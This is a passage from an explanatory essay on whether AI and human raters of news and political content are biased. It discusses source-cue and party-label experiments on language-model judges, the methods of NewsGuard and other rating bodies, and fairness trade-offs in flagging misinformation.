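Germani and Spitale think the models adopt the view they expect the author to hold and judge the statement against it. The models' explanations also suggest that they are not simply hostile to China. DeepSeek agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from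 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors than when no author was named, and slightly less with American ones.

They asked about agreement, however, and a rater with a rubric has a narrower job. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) came closer to that job by asking models to rate the strength of an argument, and also tested newer models. The paper reports 2,976 ratings of six short texts on American AI policy, Germany's limit on public debt and Swiss nuclear power. Loi registered the plan in advance and presented each text under the names of different organisations. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and the College Republicans.

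| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If GPT-6 Sol simply preferred one group, the difference would be the same in both rows. Subtracting one from the other gives

−0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

on a scale from 0 to 1, so the effect of the name depended heavily on what the text argued. A national-security argument from an anti-war group is out of character, and the model gave it a much lower score than the same words from Republicans.

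Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects above 0.05, Loi's threshold for judging effect size, on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. The older GPT-4o stayed below it on every pair. Newer models are therefore not necessarily better, although six texts are too few to rank models. The study also didn't test the texts without a source, so it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the score or naming the College Republicans raised it.

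Other recent tests are more reassuring. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, sent 800 fact-checked claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and changed only the job of the person posting. None of the models doubted a line cook or a warehouse worker more than an accountant or an executive. The models did use the profile, since they became more doubtful when told that a poster had two earlier posts rated false. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed opinions about moral dilemmas to different people and found that the attribution had a much smaller effect on the five newer models. These results suggest that current models can ignore a job title but may still react when an author seems to be on the wrong side of an argument, a cue that political texts constantly supply.

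### When the source is evidence

Some attention to sources is reasonable, because a poster's record of false claims bears on whether the next claim is true. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, and the models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Many careful readers would do the same. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference, even though repetition adds no evidence.

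Loi argues that ignoring sources is not a neutral default. When readers can't check a claim, who makes it and what they risk by making it are both informative. A conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax gives readers more reason to take the case seriously than an environmental group does, because the institute has something to lose. Loi objects that models apply this idea inconsistently. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one conversation that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, and in another that the source is important when analysing policy positions.

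The model also scored the argument partly on whether the Social Democrats would really have made it. That question is separate from whether they are credible on the subject and whether the argument is good, and a rubric could ask for each separately. For the minimum-wage article, an operator might count the newspaper's record when scoring the reliability of a claim from an unnamed official, but not when scoring the article's reasoning. The rubric has to specify which scores should take the source into account.

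### Party labels

Party names are the source cue that matters most for political scoring, and models seem to respond to them more than people do. In an earlier experiment, ten human coders read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and decided whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Some versions of a statement named a party and others did not, so the same sentence might begin "We Greens stand for" or just "We stand for". *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment by giving every version to two GPT models and two Llama models.

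Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Naming the centre-right People's Party also made a "negative" label more likely, but by less, and the effect was significant only in the analyses that allowed for differences between statements.

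Human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Their reaction was also smaller. In the analysis that matches the one for the human coders, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points for people and 46 points for the models. (The 46 and the 13.9 describe the same cue. The lower figure comes from a more cautious analysis that does not adjust for the individual statements.)

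This is partly rational, because "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague and probably does mean something different coming from the Freedom Party. But it can make research circular. If a researcher averages such labels to find out which parties oppose immigration, and the model bases its labels partly on the parties' names, the result will confirm a party's reputation even if its manifesto has changed. A news rater that sees the outlet's name could confirm the outlet's reputation in the same way.

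All four of those models are old. AlDahoul and Zaki ran a small test of party labels on open models, adding "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" to the profiles of people posting politically neutral claims. Post-training moved Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B towards doubting Republicans more, and moved OLMo 2 32B the other way. The largest shift was roughly 2.6 percentage points for a claim the model was unsure about. The direction depended on the underlying model, not the post-training recipe, which again suggests that pretraining matters. They did not test party labels on the commercial models, although many people now use those models to check political posts.

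People are a poor standard of comparison because they are biased too. *Says Who?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026) found that how convincing readers find an argument correlates with the personality they imagine its author to have. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias people's judgements of fallacies more than models' judgements, the reverse of the Austrian result. In *Judge AI* (2026), models deciding legal cases disregarded sympathy for one of the parties, which was legally irrelevant but swayed human judges. So a model may well be less biased by some cues than the person it replaces. But a model's bias has a wider reach, because the same model may score millions of articles, whereas human raters' biases vary and partly cancel out.

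### Remedies

Hiding the source is the easiest remedy, and the blind results in Germani and Spitale's experiment show why it is popular. But the model may still infer the source from the text, as GPT-4 did when it guessed politicians' parties from single tweets. Hiding the source also doesn't stop a model from reacting to the conclusion. *Poli-Bias* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether other models treated two countries in a conflict alike, found that masking the countries' names barely changed the scores. That could mean that the names did not influence the judge, or that it could still identify the countries.

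The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, recommends scoring each text twice, once with the source and once without. This seems better than only hiding the source, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the source affected the rating. An operator could then send texts with a large difference to a human reviewer.

Asking the model for reasons has had mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges with a "thinking" mode were more consistent than those without one when researchers added distractions, such as extra length, a majority opinion or a change in answer order. But asking for reasoning increased the bias in 40% of Zahraei and colleagues' conditions. When OLMo judged debates, the true side's advantage on harmful claims grew from 0.36 points to 2.86.

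The two findings are probably compatible. A model that reasons before scoring can learn to disregard length, but it is less likely to disregard whether the conclusion is true, and reasoning about the argument gives it more chances to bring that in. Written reasons are still useful to an auditor. Researchers noticed from them that DeepSeek was marking down Chinese authors for holding unexpected views, though Törnberg's warning about rationalisation applies here too.

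Splitting the rubric into narrow questions looks more promising, though the direct evidence is thin. In most of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues examined, the model had already detected that the argument had no evidence. If the only question had been "Does the text give evidence for its main claim?", the model would probably have answered correctly, and a fixed formula could then have kept the total score low. In *Poli-Bias*, which uses a version of this method, the judge scores five kinds of bias separately and must support each score with quotations. This requirement would also expose a judge that credits a text with studies the text never cites.

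Scoring qualities separately doesn't guarantee that the scores will be independent, however. The judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* scored relevance, clarity and evidence separately, and all three scores were skewed in the same direction. Questions with checkable answers ("How many sources does the article name?") should be less prone to this than questions about degree ("How well does the article support its case?"), but they also measure less of what readers care about.

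Using several models helps when their errors differ. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models labelled whether news reports attributed economic news to Russian officials, and different models' labels led to opposing conclusions about the coverage. A researcher using only one of them would not have known that the finding depended on the choice of model. But all 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested erred in the same direction, so combining them would not have removed the bias.

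*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen to span the political range, with Grok 4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. Their scores averaged 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text, −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one, and 15.5, slightly to the left, for a supposedly balanced one. Either the judges share a skewed idea of balance or the text wasn't quite balanced, and one such text isn't enough to tell which. Giving a single model several political personas is a doubtful substitute for using different models. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) found that models given a persona tend, as people do, to reason towards a favoured conclusion.

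Operators can also retrain the model on people's labels. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of political news. On strongly partisan topics, people and models agreed about which attitudes signal which ideology, but models without extra training exaggerated the connection. On election coverage, these models also linked attitudes to ideology when the human labels showed no link, apparently because the models reacted to surface features of the text. Training on human labels reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

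## Whose judgement counts as the right answer

An AI rater that closely matches its reference ratings will also reproduce any bias in them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that rates a news site from the text and dates of its articles, without seeing the site's name. Language models check each article for falsehoods, recent articles get more weight, and a simple classifier turns the totals into a rating. After training on Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for some sites, the system gave 95% of other sites the same factuality level as Media Bias/Fact Check.

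Hiding an outlet's name should stop the models from reacting to its reputation. But Media Bias/Fact Check's raters knew which outlet they were rating. If its reputation influenced them, a system that matches their labels is partly matching reputations.

### How the human rating bodies work

NewsGuard employs journalists to judge each news site against nine criteria. Every criterion is pass or fail, so a site earns all of the points or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives these weights:

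| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoids publishing a significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
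| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

The first five criteria concern credibility, and the last four concern transparency. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. An analyst drafts the rating and contacts the site about any criterion it may fail. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the result.

NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical and says there is no liberal or conservative way to have a process for posting corrections. That is convincing for corrections, where the analyst mainly looks for at least one a year. Other criteria require more judgement. For the first criterion, an analyst must decide whether visitors risk being significantly misled on "important topics". A site can also fail the news-and-opinion criterion if its choice of stories promotes a viewpoint it doesn't disclose. Whether that choice looks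 one-sided depends partly on what the analyst thinks a normal day's news contains.

The criteria also overlap. NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason for failing the second, so one finding about false content can lower a site's score by 40 points.

The other main rating bodies work differently. Media Bias/Fact Check, founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates each outlet separately for factual reporting and political bias. Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles for reliability and bias. At least three analysts read each article, with a balance of people who describe themselves as left, right and centre. The bias scale runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) warns that a score near zero can mean centrist, minimally biased or balanced, which are different things.

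AllSides runs blind surveys in which members of the public rate an outlet's articles without knowing which outlet published them. One survey had 1,125 respondents, including 250 Democrats, 491 Independents and 235 Republicans (AllSides, 2023). When 420 people rated the news channel MS NOW in December 2025, the average rating was "Left" among Democrats, Independents and Republicans (AllSides, 2025). This is good evidence of agreement across parties, although respondents sign up for the surveys and may follow politics more closely than most people. AllSides does not rate accuracy, so its labels can serve as reference ratings for slant but not for reliability.

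### How closely experts agree

If several groups of experts reach similar ratings by different methods, an operator has less reason to worry about which group to use. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including those from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After a statistical model filled in missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites, and that the differences in quality they see may be real.

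The low end of that range probably understates the agreement. One of the six sets is the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, and the researchers gave a perfect 1 to every site not on it. The site What Does It Mean therefore scored 1 on this measure, although professional fact-checkers gave it 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.11. The index's entries also come from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so the six sets represent fewer than six independent opinions.

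Experts also agree more easily when the sites range from Reuters to Natural News, which came last in the combined ratings. They differ more about some partisan sites. The progressive site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Fox News got between 0.48 and 0.61 from all three and from NewsGuard. The fact-checkers were harsher in general, which explains some of these differences, but an AI rater trained on their ratings would still treat Common Dreams very differently from one trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's.

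Lin and colleagues combined the sets into one score, which reduces the influence of any bias peculiar to one organisation. They acknowledge that a bias shared by all the organisations would remain, and conservative critics think there is one.

### The dispute over NewsGuard's scores

The Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, sorted outlets by their AllSides labels and averaged their NewsGuard scores. The Washington Examiner's *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports that "left" and "lean left" outlets averaged 91 out of 100, while "right" and "lean right" outlets averaged 66. An earlier analysis had found 93 and 66. Vazquez (2023) argues in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that the 25-point gap shows NewsGuard's role as a gatekeeper of credibility is "a complete joke". The center also objects to individual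 scores, such as the perfect 100 that USA Today kept after an audit found that some people quoted in its stories appeared to be fabricated (NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged*). The center continued its criticism in October 2026, when Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, accused the two news services of unbalanced coverage.

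Sibarium's article in the Free Beacon reports that NewsGuard gives the Chinese state-owned outlet China Daily a score of 44.5, higher than the conservative American outlets Newsmax (20), One America News Network (22.5) and The Federalist (17.5). The article also counts 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who donated to Republicans.

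Nearly all of the gap between China Daily and Newsmax comes from NewsGuard's decision to pass China Daily and fail Newsmax on the 22-point criterion for false content. Without those points, China Daily would score 22.5. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told Sibarium that China Daily did not publish false or badly misleading claims often enough to fail. He also said that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and conceded that China's control of information may make some falsehoods impossible to disprove. A government can therefore protect its newspaper's score by suppressing evidence. This is a serious weakness in comparisons between countries, but we can learn little from it about whether NewsGuard treats left-wing and right-wing American outlets alike.

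NewsGuard answers the charge of political bias with examples. *NewsGuard Response to Brendan Carr Letter* (Crovitz, 2024) replies to similar criticism from a member of the Federal Communications Commission. In it, Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive and a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Fox News scored higher than MSNBC and the Washington Examiner higher than The New York Times. He added that NewsGuard's list of recommended sites for advertisers contains more conservative outlets than liberal ones. Skibinski accused Sibarium of cherry-picking, since Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily.

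These examples show that NewsGuard does not put every conservative outlet below every liberal one, but they don't rule out bias. Fox News scores 20 points more than MSNBC, so NewsGuard could be taking 10 points off every conservative outlet and Fox would still come out ahead.

The Media Research Center's averages can't settle the question either. Each outlet's score is the score it deserves under the criteria plus any error by the analysts, so

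gap in average scores = gap in deserved scores + gap in errors

The center measured a 25-point gap, but not how much of it came from bias. Bias could account for all, some or none of the gap, since one side may publish more falsehoods. The choice of outlets also matters. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* attributes the larger number of right-leaning sites among the organisation's low ratings partly to people submitting more of those sites for review.

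NewsGuard's four transparency criteria are worth 25 points in total, so they could explain the whole gap only if every left-leaning outlet passed all four and every right-leaning outlet failed all four. Much of the gap must therefore come from the credibility criteria. Analysts have more discretion in scoring those, but a real difference in accuracy would also show up there. A table of how often each side's outlets pass each criterion would be more useful than another pair of averages.

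The Free Beacon's rating illustrates that discretion. It scores 80, and 12.5 of the 20 points it lost were for publishing content with an undisclosed conservative perspective. Whether this is fair depends on whether analysts notice an undisclosed liberal perspective as readily. The article also reports that NewsGuard cited a Free Beacon story about voter registration software as false, then removed the example after Sibarium produced web pages that supported the story. Skibinski did not concede an error and said the example had not affected the score.

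*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), an outside study of ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries, gives NewsGuard some support. The study found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets, according to the research institute's summary, Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025). It also found that in the United States, Britain and Germany, NewsGuard had missed almost no sites with substantial traffic, and that the omissions did not favour either side. This is good evidence against the suspicion that NewsGuard seeks out bad right-wing sites to rate, but weaker evidence about the scores themselves. Lühring says small partisan sites score low because they tend to lack the editorial practices that earn points under NewsGuard's criteria, which assumes that the criteria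 are the right ones.

Hiring raters from both sides doesn't eliminate the gap between the ratings of left- and right-leaning outlets. The Daily Wire reported a Media Research Center finding that Ad Fontes, whose analysts are politically mixed, marked 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable but only 32% of right-leaning ones. In *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, Ad Fontes confirms that more outlets on the left rate as highly reliable but denies that this proves bias. The result makes it less likely that the politics of NewsGuard's staff fully explain its gap. A biased rubric could still contribute to the gap at Ad Fontes, because its conservative analysts have to apply the same rubric as everyone else.

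### How language models compare with experts

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested whether language models could rate the credibility of news sources. The 2025 version of their paper covers 7,523 news sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all now old. The researchers gave each model only a site's address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. Within each company's range, larger models declined to give a score more often, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

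On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings correlated with one another at an average of 0.79, but with the expert ratings at only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which they probably share.

Some of the disagreement with experts may come from the expert ratings, which are Lin and colleagues' combined scores. Most sites lacked ratings from several of the six sources, so the combined scores include the statistical model's estimates. A language model that departs from one of these scores may therefore be disagreeing with an estimate rather than an expert.

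To look for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites that earlier researchers had placed on a left-right scale according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. They subtracted the expert score from the model's score for each site. Seven of the nine models were significantly more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones, compared with the experts. The subtraction works like this:

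model score − expert score = (quality + model error) − (quality + expert error) = model error − expert error

Comparing the models' ratings with the experts' cancels out each site's true quality, so left-leaning sites can be better on average without making the models look biased. But the comparison doesn't remove the experts' own errors. If the experts and a model were too generous to the left by the same amount, the model would appear unbiased. The audit therefore shows only that most of these models leaned left relative to the experts. If the experts themselves lean left, those models are more biased to the left than the audit suggests.

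A single sentence in the prompt could reverse the bias. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when Yang and Menczer told them to identify as a Republican, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when told to identify as a Democrat. When told to identify as an Independent, five showed no significant bias and four showed a weaker lean to the left. Ratings from the Independent role also matched the experts' ratings better than the default ones did. An operator who publishes the scores but not the prompt therefore omits something that can determine which side the scores favour.

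### Experts and the public

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared models with the public as well as with experts. They sent 22,560 prompts to three models about 27 American and 20 German outlets, in English and German, and used Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert standard. For the American public, they took trust ratings from a YouGov survey that reports each party separately. The correlations for the credibility of American outlets were:

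| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings closely matched the experts' but only weakly matched the public's. Among the public, they were closest to those of Democrats. Wenzel Neves and colleagues describe the models as closest to centre-left perceptions of American outlets. Republicans tended to trust the outlets that the experts rated lower, although the correlation was not statistically significant with only 27 outlets.

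Germany had a similar divide, partly between people with different attitudes to the media. The experts' credibility ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of Germans who largely agree with the mainstream media, at 0.40 with those of the conservative right, and at −0.08 with those of people who reject the mainstream media. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.86 to 0.93.

People disagreed much less about the political slant of American outlets. The experts' ratings of slant correlated at 0.86 with Democrats' ratings and at 0.75 with Republicans'. Evidently most people can tell which outlets are on the left and which are on the right, but they disagree about which ones to trust.

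Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem to lean left because they match the experts, not because they have a political stance of their own. That fits their data, but the models Yang and Menczer tested leaned left even when compared with experts. Models may also match the experts so closely partly because they memorized the ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, so its training data probably included some of the ratings.

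There is another reason not to read too much into the drop from experts to the public. For the comparison with experts, the models rated factual reporting, but for the comparison with the American public they rated trustworthiness, because the survey had asked about that. Suppose Mixtral had put the outlets in the same order both times. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the experts', and the experts' correlated at 0.77 with the Independents'. Its correlation with the Independents would then have to be at least

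0.84 × 0.77 − √((1 − 0.84²) × (1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.30

The actual figure was 0.08, so Mixtral must have ordered the outlets differently when the question changed. Some of the apparent distance between the models and the public therefore comes from how the question was worded.

### Politically balanced panels

An operator who doesn't want to rely on experts can recruit equal numbers of ordinary people from each side and average their ratings. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) tested this in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. Members of the public and eight professional fact-checkers rated how much they trusted 60 sites, of which 20 were mainstream outlets, 22 gave hyperpartisan accounts of real events and 18 produced fake news. The public's ratings varied with their politics, but Yang and Menczer note that the combined ratings from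 both sides correlated strongly with the fact-checkers'.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found that small, politically balanced groups judging individual articles agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

Averaging works because opposite biases cancel. If Democrats rate a mainstream outlet b points too high and Republicans rate it c points too low, then

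panel average = quality + (b − c) / 2

If Republicans underrate an outlet by as much as Democrats overrate it, the average of the two parties' ratings is right, even if both errors are large. If Republicans underrate it by more than Democrats overrate it, the average is too low. Errors that both parties make in the same direction do not cancel.

The choice of sites probably helped Pennycook and Rand's panel, because most people of either party can tell a fake news site from a national newspaper. Ranking Fox News against MSNBC would be harder.

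Overall agreement between the public and experts can also hide one party's disagreement. In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' data, the American public's overall trust ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.70, but Republicans' ratings correlated at −0.47. An operator could truthfully say that the public broadly agrees with the experts, even though Republicans rank the outlets quite differently.

As a simple substitute for a balanced panel, Yang and Menczer averaged the scores each model gave when told to act as a Democrat and as a Republican. The averages usually matched the experts better than either role's scores alone, but they were hardly better than the model's scores when told to act as an Independent.

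### Knowledge or values

All these studies check the panels against experts, so they can't show who is right when the two disagree. Who is right depends on why they disagree.

Sometimes experts and readers disagree because the experts know more. A NewsGuard analyst has looked up who owns a site and whether it published a correction in the past year, which most readers have never done. If readers changed their ratings after seeing this information, they had disagreed because they knew less, and the operator should use the experts' ratings. The American results suggest that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, since Republicans and the experts largely agreed on the outlets' political leanings. But readers can know that a newspaper leans left without knowing how often it gets its facts wrong.

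Other disagreements, such as how much weight each criterion deserves, would remain however much information people had. NewsGuard gives 22 points for avoiding false content and 12.5 for handling opinion responsibly, but its analysts' expertise doesn't make that preference better than a reader's. A balanced panel has a stronger claim than expert analysts to decide such questions.

Many political disputes are harder to classify because people also disagree about which evidence to believe. One of the claims NewsGuard counted against Newsmax as inaccurate came from an interview about Renée Good, who died in an encounter with a federal immigration agent in Minneapolis. A public safety consultant said video showed her "accelerating directly toward" the agent. Analyses by The Washington Post and The New York Times contradicted this. What happened is a question of fact, but a conservative who distrusts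 both newspapers won't accept their analyses as the answer. To test whether the disagreement is about facts, it would be better to show the panel the video and the strongest analysis from each side than to cite either newspaper.

An operator can divide the rubric in the same way. For the minimum-wage article, experts could check whether the job figures match the city's records, and a balanced panel could judge whether the article gave enough space to the workers who got a raise.

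## Whether unequal scores for left and right show a biased rater

Disputes like the one over NewsGuard's 25-point gap are common because bias and real differences in content can both produce unequal scores. Simple arithmetic shows how either could produce the same scores.

### Equal treatment, unequal flags

Suppose two political sides each post 1,000 items, and a rater flags those it judges false. The base rate, the share of items that really are false, is 20% on side A and 10% on side B. On each side, the rater catches 80% of false items and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

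| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False items | 200 | 100 |
| True items | 800 | 900 |
| False items flagged (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| True items wrongly flagged (5%) | 40 | 45 |
| Total flags | 200 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 20% | 36% |

Side A can accurately complain that it gets 60% more flags than side B, and side B that more than a third of its flags are mistakes, compared with a fifth of side A's. Both differences arise even though the rater applies the same standard to everyone, because side B has fewer false items for the rater to catch and more true ones for it to flag by mistake.

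When the error rates are equal, the gap in flags is also smaller than the gap in falsehoods:

gap in flag rates = (0.80 − 0.05) × gap in base rates = 0.75 × 10 points = 7.5 points

So a fair but imperfect rater makes the two sides look more alike than they are.

Now suppose that only 10% of the items on each side are false. A different rater catches 80% of the false items on each side but wrongly flags 13.3% of side A's true items, compared with 5% of side B's. Side A gets 80 + 120 = 200 flags and side B gets 80 + 45 = 125. The totals are the same as before, but this rater is biased against side A.

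Equal totals wouldn't prove that the rater is fair either. Suppose the base rates are the original ones and the rater still wrongly flags 5% of true items. To give side A the same 125 flags as side B, it would have to catch only 42.5% of side A's false items while catching 80% of side B's.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The same argument arose over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend at similar rates whatever their race.

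Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one followed from the other. In the terms of the example above, and with precision meaning the share of flags that are correct,

wrong-flag rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × catch rate

For side A, this gives a wrong-flag rate of 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%. If the operator wants the same 80% precision for side B's flags and still wants to catch 80% of its false items, side B's wrong-flag rate has to be 0.1/0.9 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.2%. A true post from side A would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as a true post from side B. COMPAS was in a similar position, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

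Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. Applied to false content, their three conditions are:

- Of the items that the rater gives a 70% chance of being false, 70% really are false on each side, and likewise for every other score.
- False items get the same average score on both sides.
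- True items get the same average score on both sides.

A rater can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can nearly meet them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the rater produces the scores, so it applies to human raters too.

A critic who checks enough measures will therefore almost always find an unequal one, and the operator has to decide which measures should be equal for left and right. Equal error rates seem the better aim for political content, since people who post something true should face the same risk of a wrong flag whatever their politics. A reader deciding whether to believe a flag has more reason to care about precision, the share of flags that are correct.

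These results don't justify a rater's unequal error rates. They also depend on knowing which items are false. Chouldechova warns that crime data leave out many offenders who were never caught, and that a test of the tool's fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often. The problem is worse for political content, where the record of falsehoods consists largely of judgements by people whom one side already accuses of bias.

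### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Conservatives had complained for years that social media companies punished them more often than liberals. In a 2024 Nature study, Mohsen Mosleh and four co-authors tried to get around the accusation of bias. Reason, a libertarian magazine, contrasted the study with the view of JD Vance, who blamed the disparity on political bias.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study that sampled 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded which news sites each user linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

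The team judged the links using trust ratings of 60 news sites from fact-checkers and from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, much as Pennycook and Rand had done. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* reports that a significant gap remained when only Republicans rated the sites.

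The Republicans' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, because hostility to Republicans can hardly explain them. They can be consistent with Wenzel Neves and colleagues' finding that Republicans tend to trust the outlets experts rate lower, because the 60 sites included fake news sites, which people of either party can agree about more easily than Fox News or CNN. The study is therefore good evidence about links to the worst sites, but it provides little evidence about how a fair rater should score Fox News.

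The study also doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. The suspension ratio (4.4 to 1) can't be compared directly with the similar ratio of low-quality links (4 to 1), because one counts accounts and the other counts links. Twitter may also have suspended many accounts for reasons unrelated to news, since The Hill notes that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots. The researchers, quoted in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024), claim only that a political imbalance in enforcement "need not imply bias". David Rand, a co-author, added that the users were not representative of Americans and that the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

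### Which party's posts get Community Notes

Links are a crude measure because most posts don't contain one, and a bad site can publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. They treated a post as misleading if a Community Note on it was rated "helpful", which requires approval from raters who usually disagree. The data covered 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a language model for unclear cases.

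| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were 1.54 times as likely to be rated helpful (1.5 × 1.54 ≈ 2.3).

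One objection is that Democrats may write more of the notes. Renault and colleagues reply that if those writers were flagging Republicans on weak grounds, bridging should have rejected more of their notes, but notes on Republican posts succeeded more often. By contrast, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts were rated helpful.

This reply works well against careless or spiteful notes, but less well against an imbalance in effort. If more volunteers searched Republican posts for errors, they would find more real ones, and their notes would deserve to succeed. Bridging wouldn't correct this imbalance, because it only filters the notes people write and can't add those missing from Democrats' posts.

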